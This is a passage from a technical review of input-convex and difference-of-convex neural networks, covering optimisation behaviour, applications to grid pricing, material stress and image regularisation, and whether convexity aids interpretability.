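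The procedure can still stop at a local minimum. If it starts at x = 1.5, the tangent to q has slope 1.5, and the function |x| + 1.5·ReLU(x − 2) − 1.5x is lowest at x = 2. The tangent to q at x = 2 has the same slope, so the search stops there, with g = 0.5. If it starts at x = 0.5, the tangent is flat and the search finds the global minimum at x = 0. The split doesn't give the user a quick way to tell which kind of minimum the search has found.

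### Networks trained as a difference

Engineers can train two convex parts from the start instead of splitting a finished network. *CDiNN* (Sankaranarayanan and Rengaswamy, 2021) proposes two designs. CDiNN-1 follows the sign rule except at the output, where weights can have any sign. CDiNN-2 subtracts one convex network from another. Both can fit nonconvex functions. On sin(5x)/5, for example, the mean squared error was 0.0002 for a CDiNN and 0.008 for an ICNN. The ICNN's minimum was at x = −0.5, whereas the true minima are at about −0.31 and 0.94.

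They then trained networks on three standard test functions, each with a minimum of 5, and searched for the lowest output. They used the convex–concave procedure for the CDiNNs and gradient descent for the ordinary networks.

| Function | CDiNN-1 | CDiNN-2 | Ordinary, better step sizes | Ordinary, worse step sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-humped camel (nonconvex, 2 inputs) | 5.07 | 6.97 | 8.31 | 2,001 |
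| Sum of powers (convex, 5 inputs) | 5.02 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 9.86 |
| Matyas (convex, 2 inputs) | 5.15 | 5.23 | 5.08 | 104.8 |

The convex–concave procedure's main advantage was consistency, because it has no step size to choose. Well-tuned gradient descent did about as well on the convex functions. The figures are the best from three trained networks of each kind.

This comparison tests the search methods more than the networks. All the networks had one hidden layer, and Sankaranarayanan and Rengaswamy note that any ReLU network with one hidden layer is already a CDiNN. They could therefore have used the convex–concave procedure on the ordinary networks too. Training in difference form matters more for deep networks, because it provides the split directly, whereas splitting an ordinary deep network may produce enormous halves.

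The task in a simulated pollution problem was to find the place and time of a spill, which were 0.8 and 10.02. CDiNN-1 gave 0.84 and 10.23, while an ICNN trained to be concave gave 0.91 and 12.95. The ICNN's mean squared error was 0.05, compared with 0.02 for the CDiNNs and the ordinary network. Gradient ascent on the ordinary network came almost as close as CDiNN-1 with one step size but missed badly with two others.

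Training two convex parts can also give them different roles. Zimmermann and Loho trained such pairs to recognise handwritten digits, giving one part the image and the other its negative. For a picture of a 3, the slopes of the first part followed the pen strokes. The slopes of the other part marked the gaps in the 3 where extra ink would raise the scores for 6, 8 and 9. The fully connected version was slightly more accurate than an unrestricted network (98.6 against 98.4 per cent), but the convolutional version was less accurate (98.2 against 99.2 per cent). Zimmermann and Loho could not establish the same division of roles in the halves of VGG16 and ResNet18.

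## Does convexity help people understand the network?

In a convex network, the output and slope at any one input give a lower bound on the output at every other input, but a person may still not know what the slope means or how the hidden units produce it. Slopes are easiest to understand in fields that already have a name for them. On an electricity grid, for example, the slope of the total cost is a price. An engineer may recognise what the hidden units compute in one convex network but not in another, even if both networks compute the same function.

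### Prices on an electricity grid

Zhang, Chen and Zhang (2020), in *A Convex Neural Network Solver for DCOPF with Generalization Guarantees*, train an ICNN to predict the lowest cost of meeting electricity demand. DCOPF, or DC optimal power flow, is a standard linear model for finding the cheapest way to run a grid. Their small example has one location and three generators, which cost $1, $2 and $3 per megawatt. If each generator can supply 10 megawatts, the lowest cost of supplying x megawatts is

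C(x) = max{x, 2x − 10, 3x − 30}.

At a demand of 15 megawatts, the cost is $20 and the slope is 2. Grid operators call this slope the marginal price, because it is the cost of supplying one more megawatt. It equals $2 here because the $1 generator is running at capacity and the $2 generator has spare capacity.

Because the network is convex, the $2 price bounds the effect of a change in demand of any size. Cutting demand by t megawatts saves at most $2t, and raising it by t megawatts costs at least $2t more. Suppose a factory offers to cut its demand for $2.50 per megawatt. The operator can refuse without running the network again, because the saving can't exceed $2 per megawatt.

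Convexity also helps a reader infer the prices between known ones. With one input, the slope, which is the price here, never decreases, so if the price is $2 at both 12 and 18 megawatts, it is $2 everywhere in between. An ordinary network could match both prices and still give a very different one at 15 megawatts.

At exactly 20 megawatts, the $2 generator is full and the $3 generator hasn't started. Using one megawatt less saves $2 and using one more costs $3, so the slope set runs from 2 to 3. Zhang and colleagues report that the usual convention is to take the highest price, which here is $3. The ICNN x + ReLU(x − 10) + ReLU(x − 20) computes C, but automatic differentiation returns a slope of 2 at this point, a dollar below the conventional price. Liu and colleagues recover the full slope set, including both prices, from the multipliers.

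Prices also show which generators are running. A generator that costs less than the price runs at full capacity, and one that costs more is off. Zhang and colleagues use this rule to work out the schedule from the predicted slopes, and in their tests more than 93 per cent of the schedules were optimal. The method they build on derives prices from the slopes of an ordinary network in the same way, so convexity isn't needed to interpret the slope as a price, though it does add the bound.

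Hydropower planners use a similar slope, though it usually comes from an optimisation model rather than a neural network. *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts* (2026) defines the water value as the reduction in future costs from storing one more unit of water. At a kink, the definition includes every possible slope, so the water has a range of values.

### Stress in a material

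*Polyconvex neural-network surrogates with learned paired directional features for anisotropic hyperelastic homogenization* (2026) trains networks to predict the energy stored in a deformed material. Engineers who model rubber-like materials read the slope of this energy with respect to strain as the stress, and its Hessian as the stiffness. Suppose a rod stores 100e² megajoules per cubic metre when it stretches by a fraction e of its length. At e = 0.01, the stress is 2 megapascals and the stiffness is 200 megapascals, so stretching the rod by a further 0.001 of its length adds 0.2 megapascals of stress.

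One of the networks in that paper has no restriction on its curvature, and that network's slope is also a stress. In a rod, convexity adds a guarantee that the stress never falls as the strain grows.

The guarantee is harder to use for sheets and solid blocks, because the networks are usually convex in quantities calculated from the deformation, not in the deformation itself. *Constitutive Priors for Inverse Design* (Han and Bahmani, 2026) uses three such quantities, including J, the factor by which the material's volume changes.

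Suppose, for example, that a flat sheet stretches by factors a and b in two directions, so its area changes by a factor of J = ab. The energy (J − 1)² is convex in J but not jointly in a and b, because it is 0 at (a, b) = (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) but about 0.32 at their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25). An engineer can still read the correct stress at each deformation, but can't use it to draw conclusions about other deformations, as an operator can with a price.

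Partially convex networks add another difficulty because their context may have no clear meaning. Han and Bahmani use one network for a family of materials and give each specimen a code, a short list of numbers learned along with the weights. They warn that the codes may not be physically meaningful. An engineer can therefore get the stress for a given code without knowing what changing the code would mean in a laboratory.

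Other models use known material properties as the context. *Mixture of Polyconvex Neural Potentials for Parametric Hyperelasticity* (2026) explains that even these properties enter through an unconstrained branch of the network. The engineer knows what the context is, but has to analyse an ordinary network to learn how it affects the energy.

### Filters in image reconstruction

Some convex networks for image reconstruction have hidden units that a person can examine directly. *A Neural-Network-Based Convex Regularizer for Inverse Problems* (Goujon, Neumayer and colleagues, 2022) presents a learned convex regulariser with one hidden layer. Each filter, a small grid of weights, slides across the image and produces a response at every pixel. A convex curve converts each response into a penalty, and the regulariser adds up the penalties.

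Take a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, and give it the penalty curve

ψ(t) = 5t² if |t| ≤ 0.1, and |t| − 0.05 otherwise.

A difference of 0.02 between neighbouring pixels is probably noise, and the slope of the penalty there is 0.2. A difference of 0.5 may be the edge of an organ, and the slope there is only 1, whereas it would be 5 if the curve were 5t² everywhere. A reader can therefore see from the plot that the penalty smooths out small differences without shrinking large ones much. If the curve is |t| and the filters take horizontal and vertical differences, the result is total variation, a classical method that specialists already know.

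Goujon and colleagues trained networks with 32 filters each to remove noise from photographs. In one network, eight filters had no effect. The others responded to patterns with different orientations and levels of detail, and many of the penalty curves resembled a smoothed absolute value function.

They also looked for the one-dimensional signal with the lowest penalty, given a fixed total. When they scaled the signal down before applying the penalty, the best signal was smooth, because its differences fell on the rounded part of the curves. When they scaled it up, the best signal had flat stretches and sharp jumps. A person could have predicted both results from the plots.

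After Goujon and colleagues removed the unused filters, their networks typically had 3,000 to 5,000 parameters. A deep ICNN they trained for comparison had 745,344. They say such a network is too deep for anyone to interpret the role of each parameter.

*Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* simplifies the design further by using one curve for all the filters. A filter with scaling factor α has the penalty ψ(αt)/α². With the curve above, the penalty changes from rounded to straight at |t| = 0.1/α, so a reader can tell from α alone how large a difference the filter treats as an edge. Melnyk and Neumayer say that sharing a curve makes the regulariser easier to interpret.

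The simplicity comes from having one hidden layer, not from convexity. *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* also describes a nonconvex version with the same kind of filters and about the same number of parameters (roughly 15,000). Its curves are just as easy to plot. Convexity does help by ruling out local minima that are not global, so a reader who understands the penalty also knows what the final image minimises.

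For a scan of 512 × 512 pixels, the regulariser's slope is a list of 262,144 exact numbers, which few people could make sense of. It is easier to interpret when displayed as an image because, as Goujon and colleagues explain, it should approximate the noise in the scan. The slope of a classifier's score can also be displayed as an image, but it shows only how small changes to each pixel would affect the score, not what the network has recognised.

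### One curve per input

Some models give each input its own curve, so a person can plot its effect. *Sparse Constitutive Neural Networks for Hyperelasticity* (2026) does this for three measures of deformation, each with a small convex network. The outputs add up to a number Φ, and the energy is S·exp(Φ/S) minus a constant, where S is greater than 1. The slope of the energy with respect to each measure is the slope of that measure's curve times exp(Φ/S). The same part of a curve therefore has about 2.7 times as much effect at Φ = S as at Φ = 0. The full model sums several such energy terms, so the plots help an engineer compare the measures within a term but don't show the stress directly.

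Suau and colleagues give the example of a pendulum, where gravity and the motor act independently, so each can have its own curve. A reader could check the curve for gravity, which should be zero when the pendulum is vertical and flatten out as the pendulum approaches the horizontal. But if the network also includes an unrestricted term for both inputs together, part of gravity's effect can move into that term without changing any prediction, and the curve for gravity alone may mislead the reader.

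A lattice model's parameters are readable because they are its outputs at the points of a regular grid. The model interpolates between these points. Gupta and colleagues (2018) studied models with diminishing returns, where each increase in an input adds less to the output than the one before. If the stored values on a one-input grid are 0, 5, 8 and 9, the steps between them are 5, 3 and 1, so a reader can see that the returns diminish. The weights of an ICNN don't correspond to outputs in this way.

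*Global Optimization Networks* (2022) uses lattices to find and understand the input with the highest output. Its experiments suggest that concave functions are generally too restrictive for this purpose, so it instead requires a function to have a single peak and never rise as the input moves away from it. A bell curve meets this condition but isn't concave. The condition is enough for someone who only wants to know where the best input is and that there is no other peak. But without concavity they lose the tangent bound, because the slope far from the peak of a bell curve is almost zero and doesn't limit how high the peak can be.

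### Do nonnegative weights make hidden units readable?

An ICNN's nonnegative weights don't determine what its units represent. For example, two different ICNNs can compute the same electricity cost C(x). One computes x + ReLU(x − 10) + ReLU(x − 20). The other starts with the unit z = ReLU(x − 10) and computes 3x − 30 + ReLU(z − 2x + 30).

| Demand | Cost | ReLU(x − 10), in both networks | ReLU(x − 20), in the first network | ReLU(z − 2x + 30), in the second network |
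|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 15 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 25 | 45 | 15 | 5 | 0 |

The unit ReLU(x − 20) gives the output of the $3 generator. The unit that replaces it in the second network falls as demand rises and doesn't match anything an operator would measure.

Zhang and colleagues try to give the units in their last hidden layer a meaning by setting the output weights to the generators' costs and treating the units' values as the generators' outputs. But these weights alone don't force the units to take the right values. At a demand of 15 megawatts, the correct outputs are 10, 5 and 0, which cost $20. The outputs 0, 10 and 0 also cost $20, although they supply only 10 megawatts.

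*Exploiting Layerwise Convexity of Rectifier Networks with Sign Constrained Weights* (2017) introduced sign constraints partly to make ReLU networks geometrically interpretable. Suppose a score is a sum of ReLUs with positive weights, and an input is acceptable only if its score is zero. Every unit must then be off for an acceptable input. Each unit turns on for inputs on one side of a flat boundary, so a person can see exactly which units caused a given input to be rejected.

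*Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data* (2018) applied nonnegative weights to autoencoders, networks that turn an input into a set of hidden values and then rebuild the input from them. The aim was to make each unit represent a recognisable part of the input. For instance, if units can only add ink to a picture, the network has to assemble a ring from pieces, because it can't fill in a disc and then erase the middle. The paper reports that the restriction didn't reduce classification accuracy.

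An ICNN is less likely to learn features that match parts of its input, because it doesn't reconstruct the input and because the weights applied directly to the input can have any sign. A unit can therefore respond to one pixel minus another. The nonnegativity constraint on the other weights guarantees only that raising a hidden value, with the input held fixed, never lowers the output.

If the first-layer weights were also nonnegative, adding ink could never lower any score. Zimmermann and Loho tested networks with this property on handwritten digits. Their convolutional versions had a median accuracy of 98.5 per cent, compared with 99.2 per cent for both ordinary and input-convex convolutional networks. Networks with this property aren't necessarily easier to understand, either. Ink that closes the gaps in a 3 can't lower the score for 3, even though it makes the digit look like an 8. To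 see why the network changes its answer from 3 to 8, a person has to compare the scores for both digits.

### Evidence from users

Researchers often present shape constraints as an aid to understanding. *Hard Shape-Constrained Kernel Machines* (2020) says they help interpretability and gives examples such as utility functions, which economists expect to be increasing and concave. Readers more easily accept a curve with the shape they expect, but a constraint produces that shape whatever the data, so the shape isn't evidence that the expectation was right.

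*ParamBoost* (2026) shows how checking an assumption about convexity can change a model. It fits smooth curves to each input, without a neural network, and one of its tests uses data on people's choice of transport. If a trip's attractiveness is a convex, decreasing function of travel time, each extra minute puts people off less than the one before. The researchers found that this assumption wasn't justified for bus and rail, so they made those curves concave, so that each extra minute puts people off more. They judged the constrained curves more meaningful than the original ones and the loss of accuracy modest.

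The researchers made that judgement themselves, without testing whether transport planners made better decisions. Goujon and colleagues likewise interpreted their own filters and didn't test whether other people could use them to predict what the regulariser would do. Without an experiment in which people use both convex and ordinary networks, it remains unproven that convexity helps users.

Such an experiment could show people a network's output and slope at one input and ask them to judge statements about other inputs. In the electricity example, one statement might be "Cutting demand by 8 megawatts saves at most $16." The experiment should also include statements that people can't judge from the slope, such as whether a variable with zero slope at that input matters at other inputs. Convexity could make people overconfident if they forget that the bound applies to the learned cost, not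 the real one.

Convexity may help auditors even if they don't understand the whole network. According to *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (2026), shape constraints make models easier to audit and to defend to regulators, and ordinary accuracy tests don't measure these benefits. An auditor can confirm that a network obeys the sign rule by checking its weights, without working out what any unit represents.

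The same paper argues that a small loss of accuracy means little unless researchers also report how much accuracy the model would lose without the constrained inputs. A flat curve is convex, so a model can satisfy the constraint by ignoring an input and relying on others. The curve for that input may then look reasonable but reveal little about how the model makes its predictions.

### How researchers read large language models

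Researchers who study large language models usually ask what the activity inside a network represents. One method is to see which inputs activate a single neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that ideally each correspond to one concept.

Other researchers translate a network's internal activity into text, which is easier to read than a list of numbers but may leave out or misstate what the activity represents.

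The supporting slope of a convex network limits how far the output could fall if the input changed, but it doesn't show what the network has detected. People can learn that by other methods, such as finding a neuron that responds to mentions of temperature, though these don't show how far the output could fall.

Methods that examine neurons don't assume convexity, which would be false for most language tasks. For example, a model's score for the word "warm" should be highest at moderate temperatures, but a convex function of temperature can't be higher in the middle than at both ends. Researchers could also use these methods on a deep ICNN, whose hidden units need just as much explanation as those of an ordinary network.
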